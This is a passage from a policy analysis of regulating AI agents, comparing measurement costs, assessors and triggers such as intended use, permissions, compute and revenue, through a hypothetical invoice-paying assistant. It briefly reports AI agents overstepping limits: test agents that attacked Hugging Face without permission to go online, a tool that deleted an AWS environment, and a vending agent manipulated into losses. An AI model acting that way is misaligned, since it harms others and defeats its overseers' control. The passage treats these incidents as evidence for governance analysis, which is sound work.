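Penalties need the opposite rule, one that gives developers the benefit of the doubt as a breath test does for drivers. If a developer could be fined only when the bottom of the interval was above eight hours, there could be no fines for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol (under METR's standard scoring), although the estimates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are above 11 hours. If the estimate alone were enough, a developer could be fined because of METR's choice of tasks. Neither rule would work until the intervals were much narrower.

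The scores are an even weaker basis for bans. Cohen and colleagues want to ban highly capable long-term planning agents, but the nearest available measure is a time horizon, which is only a stand-in for planning. A mistake could remove a harmless product from the market or leave a dangerous one on it, and a later correction might not undo the damage.

Regulators can still punish conduct that does not depend on a score. They could fine a firm for hiding a test result, or for claiming that a clerk approves every payment when the product's settings show otherwise.

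## What does measurement cost, and who pays for it?

The cost of a graded scheme depends partly on how many scores it needs, and one product can need many. Suppose the firm sells its invoice assistant to 200 companies. Each customer chooses whether a clerk approves every payment, only payments above €500, or none, and whether the assistant can only pay invoices or can also email suppliers. That makes six possible configurations, including versions A, B and C. A fourth would let the assistant argue with suppliers by email while a clerk still approved every payment.

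Each extra option multiplies the number of configurations. If customers could also choose between two language models, there would be 12, and an option to delete the assistant's memory every night would double that to 24.

| What the score describes | Scores for one release | Scores a year, with a release every month |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | 1 | 12 |
| Each configuration the firm offers | 6 | 72 |
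| Each customer's actual use | 200 | 2,400 |

A time horizon is a property of the model, so one score would serve every customer, while directness of impact depends on the configuration. Actual supervision can differ even between companies with identical settings, since a clerk at one may read every draft while a clerk at another approves them unread.

### When a score expires

The yearly figures assume that every release makes the old scores invalid, which a release certainly can do. If the developer improves the underlying model, the assistant may start to settle disputes that it used to pass to the clerk. The assistant can also do more without a person if it gets a new email tool or a customer raises the €500 limit.

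In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose "live certification", in which each certificate would list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lose its status if one of them changed materially. Aviation has a similar rule, but companies may update AI systems far more often than aviation firms change their operations. Brundage and colleagues also note that experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

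The EU's AI Act partly addresses this for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of software architecture as an example. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that its provider specified and assessed beforehand do not count as substantial modifications.

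*AI Agents Under EU Law* applies this test to agents. An agent that picks a tool from a documented catalogue has not changed substantially if its maker foresaw, tested and documented the behaviour. An update to the model's weights may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. The hardest case is unplanned drift. For example, version C's memory might carry bargaining habits from one negotiation to the next. If the firm could not detect this, it could not show that C still matched the system the assessor approved.

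For a product with monthly releases, the cost of measurement depends largely on the definition of a material change. If ten of the year's releases only fix bugs and two add a tool or a new model, the firm needs 12 configuration scores instead of 72. A firm that decided for itself which changes were material would have an incentive to classify very few that way.

It might also miss some. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers replace a model's weights behind the same web address without notice. If the invoice firm's provider did this, the firm would be selling a different product under an old score. A duty to re-score would therefore need a matching duty on model developers to announce changes.

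### What a test costs

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 to run agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, science, web navigation and customer service. That is less than $2 a run, but one score takes many runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on most of these benchmarks at roughly $800 in model fees. The most expensive agent cost up to $2,829 on a single benchmark.

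At $800 a score, the firm would pay $57,600 a year to re-score its six configurations every month, or $1.92 million a year to re-score monthly for each of its 200 customers. These figures are rough guides, because the benchmarks measure whether agents succeed, not how agentic they are. They also leave out staff costs. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week, and that their common testing system cut this to hours. If a government paid for shared tools like this, it would lower the cost for every firm.

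Repeated testing increases the cost further. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that a development cycle can involve dozens of runs, each costing several hundred dollars even on one of the cheaper benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the average price of running that benchmark has stayed roughly constant, but some models now cost thousands of dollars to test. It adds that high prices have pushed benchmarking towards private companies, which publish only part of their data.

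Measuring time horizons also takes skilled people. The people METR times on its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At €80 an hour, one attempt at an eight-hour task would cost €640, and one at a 160-hour task would cost €12,800. Evaluators can reuse the human times for later models, but they need longer tasks as models improve.

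An outside assessment of documents and procedures is a different kind of expense. BSI, a British standards and certification company, issued a price list in October 2025 for third-party assessments under the AI Act, though it did not yet have official authority to carry them out. The prices in BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) give this first-year bill for a firm with one site, assuming five days on its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping):

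| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Application | €6,535 |
| Lowest annual management fee | €2,720 |
| Quality management system, five days at €2,390 | €11,950 |
| Technical documentation, minimum three days at €4,356 | €13,068 |
| Total | €34,273 |

If a modification required another three days and a new certificate, it would cost €14,156. Twelve a year would come to nearly €170,000.

The invoice firm would not owe any of this, because paying suppliers is not a high-risk use. Even many high-risk uses need no outside assessor. According to a summary of Article 43 by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, seven of the eight areas in the Act's list of high-risk uses fall under self-assessment.

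Cihon and colleagues argue that reading an agent's code costs less than running it and removes the risk of harm during the test. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, supports the safety claim. The cost claim is plausible, though they do not put a price on either method. For the invoice assistant, an inspector could cover all six configurations by reading the three approval settings and the two lists of tools once. After each release, software could report only the settings that had changed. But the inspector would need the firm's source code.

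### Who does the measuring

Self-assessment is the cheapest option, since the firm already has the code and pays only for its employees' time, but it also has the most obvious conflict of interest.

Hiring an outside assessor does not necessarily remove that conflict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits in which the developer chose the "external" assessor, paid it, set the scope and sometimes could veto publication of bad results. Brundage and colleagues want rules against making payment depend on the findings, but they consider this insufficient because an assessor may still soften a report to win the next contract, a danger they compare to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. Insurers have a reason to want accurate scores because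 they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Little evidence exists yet on how well any of these arrangements works, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular one.

Regulators can do the testing themselves. For AI used in law enforcement, immigration and asylum, the Act makes the market surveillance authority the assessor in some cases, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. A regulator does not depend on the developer for its income, and the law can give it a right to see confidential information, but it needs specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field of specialist safety evaluators probably employs only a few hundred people. If 300 specialists each worked 220 days a year and a score took one person five days, they could produce 13,200 scores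 a year. Monthly scores for the invoice firm's 200 customers would use 18% of that capacity.

Smaller countries may also depend on larger ones. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and the joint tests run by government AI safety institutes in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the UK led the testing, and the published record does not show Kenya running the models. Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling its computing power, funding and model access were at most partially independent.

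| Assessor | Price | Independence | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | Staff time | Weakest | Its own code and settings |
| Outside assessor | About €34,000 for a first assessment at BSI's prices | Depends on who chooses and pays | What the contract allows |
| Regulator | Public money or fees | Strongest, if it controls its own resources | What the law lets it demand |

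None of these assessors automatically has all the relevant information, because it is split among three parties. The developer of the language model can test the model but may not know that the invoice firm has connected it to a bank account. The firm knows the tools and the default limits. Only the customer can see whether its clerk reads the drafts.

A law could require each of them to report the part it knows. The developer would publish one set of model results, and thousands of products could rely on it. The firm would list what its software can do, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats as a provider's basic compliance task. The list should cover the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For accounting agents, the paper's entries include extracting data from invoices, checking them against purchase orders, and triggering payment through a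 bank's software. Compiling such a list for two tool sets would take the invoice firm some staff time but no test runs. Each customer would report how often its clerk rejected or changed a payment. This would be the hardest part to collect, because 200 companies that had only bought some software would become subject to reporting rules.

### Small firms

A fixed fee weighs more heavily on a firm with few customers. Spread over 200 customers, the €34,273 bill comes to €171 each. A very small firm with ten customers would get BSI's 20% discount and still pay €2,742 per customer, 16 times as much. It would need a discount of about 95% to bring its fee down to €171 per customer. Under the AI Act, assessors must reduce their fees in proportion to a small provider's size, according to the European Commission's *Article 62* page. Some microenterprises may also use a simplified quality system, according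 to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 63 Derogations for Specific Operators*.

Scoring each customer's use separately would remove the disadvantage, since a firm with ten customers would need only ten scores. But at $800 a month, scoring each customer's use would cost $9,600 a year.

The quality system can cost more than the assessment. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) summarises the think tank's study for the European Commission, which estimated that a new system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS stresses that only providers of high-risk AI systems need one, and that the costs fall once it exists. That helps established companies more than new ones. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quotes the study's warning that the upfront cost of one procedure might be too high for small and medium-sized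 firms and "effectively impose an entry barrier".

### Interpretation costs money too

A binary label avoids scoring, but firms still have to find out whether it applies to them. The AI Act's high-risk category is such a label, and economists could not agree on how much it would cover. The Center for Data Innovation classed sectors making up about 35% of the economy, by value, as high-risk. CEPS objected that the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors, and assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate was essentially about the share that would count as high-risk.

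Unclear rules add to the cost of compliance. In a proposal to amend the Act, available from the Council of the EU, the Commission acknowledged that delays and missing standards "risk significantly increasing the compliance costs". *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents, so their providers had to rely on their own reading of the Act.

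In the earlier example, a binary label leaves 50 of 1,000 products hard to classify. If each hard case needs €20,000 of legal advice and five of them go to court at €200,000 each, interpretation costs €2 million, or €2,000 per product. Outside assessment of all 1,000 at BSI's prices would cost about €34 million. Court rulings also last longer than scores, because later firms can rely on them and a score may lapse with the next release.

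However, developers lose less value by cutting products back under a graded scheme. In the earlier example, they lose €5 million with four steps and €20 million with a single line. Ignoring spending on the duties themselves, four steps would be worth having only if scoring and disputes together cost less than €17 million, or €17,000 per product.

### Cheaper ways to score

A regulator could cut the cost by giving every product a high default score and letting its maker pay for an assessment to lower it. If a lower tier would save a maker €50,000 and an assessment costs €34,000, the maker will pay only if it thinks the chance of a lower tier is above 68%. The regulator would then pay for no assessments. However, some harmless products would keep heavy duties because their makers, many of them small, could not afford to prove them harmless.

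Scoring by product family would avoid a separate test for each of the six configurations. The assessor could test the most permissive one, which emails suppliers and pays without approval, and apply its score to all six, but that would be unfair to customers whose clerk approves everything. Alternatively, the assessor could approve a range in advance, such as either tool set with any payment limit up to €500, much as the AI Act exempts planned changes to systems that keep learning. Only customers who went outside the range would need a new score.

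Families should not be too broad, though. Ndzomga tested whether results from part of a benchmark could replace results from all of it. When the agents used a harness that was not in the earlier data, the partial results ranked them well, with about 90% of pairs in the right order, but predicted their actual scores much less accurately. Using only tasks of medium difficulty cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The rankings would help a regulator decide which products to inspect first, but a tier boundary depends on the score itself.

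The most promising way to save money is to measure carefully only near a boundary. Suppose an inspector reads the code of all 1,000 products for €2,000 each and sends the 100 closest to a boundary for a €34,000 assessment. The total is €5.4 million, compared with €34 million for assessing every product. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026), which studies how to choose between two agents on a limited budget, cautions that the same fraction of a benchmark's tasks can settle one comparison but, in another, save money while testing the wrong kinds of task.

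This approach works only for tiers, not for a smooth scheme. Its cost depends on how many products fall near a line, and developers have reasons to place their products there. With 300 close cases instead of 100, the total rises to €12.2 million. If each of the four boundaries also caused as much legal expense as the single line, disputes would add €8 million. The graded scheme would then cost €20.2 million to run, above the €17 million limit, compared with €13.4 million for 100 close cases.

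## Would a different trigger work better?

Much of the cost of a graded scheme comes from finding out how agentic each product is. A legislature could avoid that cost by tying obligations to a fact that somebody already knows, such as what customers use the software for, which accounts it can reach, or how much its developer earns.

### What people use it for

The EU's high-risk list is the best-known trigger based on use. Most of the AI Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that many agents fall outside that category. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The maker knows the intended use before anyone writes code, so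 the check takes little effort and can be done early.

It is not always obvious whether an agent is high-risk, though. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) treats agents that carry out financial transactions as likely to be high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reads the list of high-risk uses more narrowly. On its reading, an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. The narrower reading fits better, because the list names particular uses, not transactions in general. Version C of the invoice assistant might still become high-risk if the firm let it decide which freelancers were reliable enough to pay in advance.

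Because the category depends on intention, a firm can describe its product as general office software and let customers discover that it also ranks job applicants. The list also misses risks from agent behavior that can arise in any field. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version, installed at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Shopkeeping is not on the list and the losses were trivial, but an agent that easy to manipulate could lose far more if it could pay any invoice.

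Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that use-based rules can also cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions that could materially affect someone's access to a job. On their reading, a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They add that users can do little about faults that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive.

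### What it has permission to do

Permissions are the technical rights a system holds, such as the right to read a mailbox or send a bank transfer. The firm can list them from its settings before launch, and an inspector can check the list quickly. A trigger based on permission to pay without a clerk would cover C and both the scripted and unscripted versions of B, but not A.

A permission trigger can also exempt harmless autonomous agents. Safin and Balta think an agent with read-only access can run almost unsupervised even in regulated settings. Their example is an agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries for a supervisor to read.

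However, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) identifies two risks that reviewing permissions one at a time would miss. One is composition, in which permissions that are harmless separately become dangerous together. Suppose one agent can edit suppliers' bank details and another can pay approved invoices. Neither can steal money alone, but a fraudster who tricks the first into changing a supplier's account number will receive the second's payments to that supplier. The other risk is gatekeeping, in which an agent cannot reach sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access.

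A developer could avoid the trigger by having the software work in a browser where the clerk is already logged in to the bank. The software would have no payment permission of its own, so the law would also have to count permissions it uses through someone else's account. Another problem is that a list of permissions includes only what people meant to allow. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to go online, although a list would have shown that they could run code.

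### A single action

Whatever the product, a rule could require a person's approval for any payment above €1,000 or any deletion that nobody can undo. The firm would know the payment limit in advance, and its software could easily check each amount. Deletions are harder to classify, since a company with a week-old backup can recover some of what it lost.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar division. Agents would have standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, while permissions in fields such as health care would adapt to the risk. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, want human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing, health care or finance. They consider review meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, authority and time to stop the action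 before it does harm.

An approval rule for deletions might have prevented the AWS interruption, in which an AI tool chose to delete and recreate an environment. The easiest way around a payment limit is to split the payment. For example, version C could pay a €1,500 invoice in two parts. In the US, banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A drafter could similarly apply the payment limit to the total paid to one supplier within a month.

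That would not help with harm spread over many people, such as a day of wrong €400 payments by version B to different suppliers.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. Governments would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but they often discover these capabilities only after training or release, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Compute is a proxy for dangerous capabilities that a developer can estimate before training starts, and a high threshold affects only a few large companies.

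The compute figure is easy to obtain because developers report it themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU, the US nor the UK has an independent technical way to verify it. They also cannot check whether a developer has avoided the threshold through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave substantial parts of their work out of the figure if the rules let them ignore repeated computation and abandoned branches of training.

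Compute has also become a worse guide to capability. Caputo (2025) points to growing evidence that developers are moving away from ever-larger pretraining runs, the first and traditionally most expensive stage of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Dozens of such models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. The threshold will also cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports projections of about 30 above the line by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

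Training compute's main weakness as a trigger for agent obligations is that it does not depend on a system's tools or supervision, so it cannot distinguish versions A, B and C.

### The developer's size

Illinois bases its triggers on both compute and revenue. Its SB 315, enacted in 2026, puts some duties on any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and heavier ones on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California and New York use the same revenue threshold, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but only Illinois requires yearly independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

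A company already knows its revenue, and the sharp cutoff at $500 million matters little. Suppose the extra duties cost $2 million a year and the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It would gain by staying below the cutoff only if its revenue would otherwise have been between $500 million and $510 million.

But revenue is a poor measure of risk for a new company. A start-up that spent $2 billion on research before selling anything would escape the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover it, because it applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

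They prefer to regulate the company because many dangers come from its activities as a whole, including weak security and the internal use of models. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, supports their view. A company-wide duty can also require regular reports, so nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already treats related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They are more concerned by the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer to it. A spending threshold also misses firms that build agents on other companies' models, so the invoice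 firm would have no obligations however many suppliers its software paid.

### Rules, standards and reasonable care

All five triggers are meant to settle in advance who has duties. A legislature could instead leave much of that to the courts. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards. In its example, a rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard bans releasing "hazardous" substances and a court later decides which substances are hazardous. On this definition, a law that required "AI agents" to register without defining the term would be a standard, even though its outcome is yes or no.

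Rules cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. Suppose a detailed rule for payment software costs €1 million to write and €1,000 for each firm to follow, while a standard costs €100,000 to write and €10,000 in legal advice for each firm. The rule is cheaper in total once more than 100 firms sell such software. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, therefore recommends rules for frequent conduct and standards for conduct so varied that any one situation is rare. Invoice payment is frequent enough for a rule, but hardly anyone would have written one in advance for test agents that break into another company.

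The most familiar standard is the duty to take reasonable care. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. The duty could also apply to every system, with agenticness as one factor for the court. American judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. In the earlier example, a clerk who checked a hundred €400 invoices would cut version B's expected losses from €400 to €40 a day. Leaving out the checks would be careless if they cost €60 a day, but not if they cost €600. The court would consider how version B worked without having to score it.

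A standard is also harder to game, because a court can see that approving 200 messages with one button is not supervision. But it usually works only after someone has been harmed and sued, and a small supplier may decide that a late payment isn't worth a lawsuit. Rossini (2026) also writes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the law on liability for agents still has essential gaps, especially for model developers.

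A duty of care doesn't remove the cliff edge either. Kaplow notes that liability for carelessness is all or nothing, since taking slightly more care can free someone from paying anything. People unsure where the line is may therefore take too much care, as doctors may by ordering unnecessary tests. A firm worried about liability might make a clerk approve €5 payments.

### Mixed designs

A legislature could use a broad yes-or-no trigger for inexpensive basic duties, then add graded duties for the systems that meet it. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* proposes a permanent log and a way to reach a human for every agent on a hosting platform, with optional higher tiers for regulated industries. A legislature could make the higher tiers compulsory and add incident reporting to the basic duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls such reporting a critical first step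 towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. Legislatures would need that data to set the tiers well.

The gate does not help if the next tier adds a large cost all at once. In the earlier example, each 0.1 of agenticness was worth €100,000. If the gate cost €5,000 and a second tier at 0.5 cost another €195,000, developers would still reduce the agenticness of every product between 0.5 and 0.695. The duties behind the gate would have to increase gradually, for example by requiring review of a larger sample of payments as agenticness rises.

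The law could also presume that a product belongs in a high tier and let its developer prove otherwise. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but their developers may argue that they don't. The developer has the evidence, and Kaplow finds that self-reporting tends to be efficient when the people regulated can get information much more cheaply than the government can. He also warns that some will gather information only to decide what to report. A developer might test six configurations and submit only the best result, so the law should require it to submit all six. Rebuttal would cost less if it rested on a simple fact, such as a daily spending cap, than if it needed an outside assessment.

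Duties could also rise with permissions. With Safin and Balta's levels, the law could require a log for software that only reads, a log and a review of sampled work for software that makes reversible changes, and a spending cap or prior approval for software that makes payments. A developer who gives up a permission to get lighter duties makes the product less able to cause harm, unlike one who ends each session after ten steps to lower a planning score. To deal with Parisel's objections, the law would have to assess connected agents together and treat the power to grant access as a permission. Permission to run any code belongs at the top level because it can help an agent gain other permissions.

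### The invoice assistant under every option

The table assumes that the invoice firm has revenue of €20 million and uses a model from a developer above both the compute and revenue lines. It also assumes that the presumption applies to any product that connects a language model to a company's accounts.

| Option | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: EU high-risk list | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk unless it assesses people's creditworthiness |
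| Permission to pay without a clerk | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Approval for payments above €1,000 | No change | No change, since the clerk approves everything above €500 | Must stop for large payments, but not for messages |
| Training compute | Duties fall on the model's developer | Same as A | Same as A |
| Developer's revenue | Duties fall on the model's developer | Same as A | Same as A |
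| Reasonable care | Did the clerk read the drafts? | Did small payments need a check? | Could anyone have noticed and stopped the harm? |
| Wide gate (acts without confirmation), graded duties behind it | Outside the gate | Log, incident reports, small review sample | Log, incident reports, larger sample |
| Presumption of a high tier | Rebuts it by showing that a clerk sends every payment | Could rebut it with a daily cap | Probably stays in the high tier |
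| Duties graded by permission | Log and sample review, which the clerk already does | Log and daily cap | Log, daily cap and approval of new payment terms |

Version C's effect on 400 small suppliers, who each agree to wait 75 days for payment, is still the hardest harm to cover. No single payment is large, and no use is on the EU's list. If a person had to approve new payment terms, they would review each agreement, but they would also need to see the running total.
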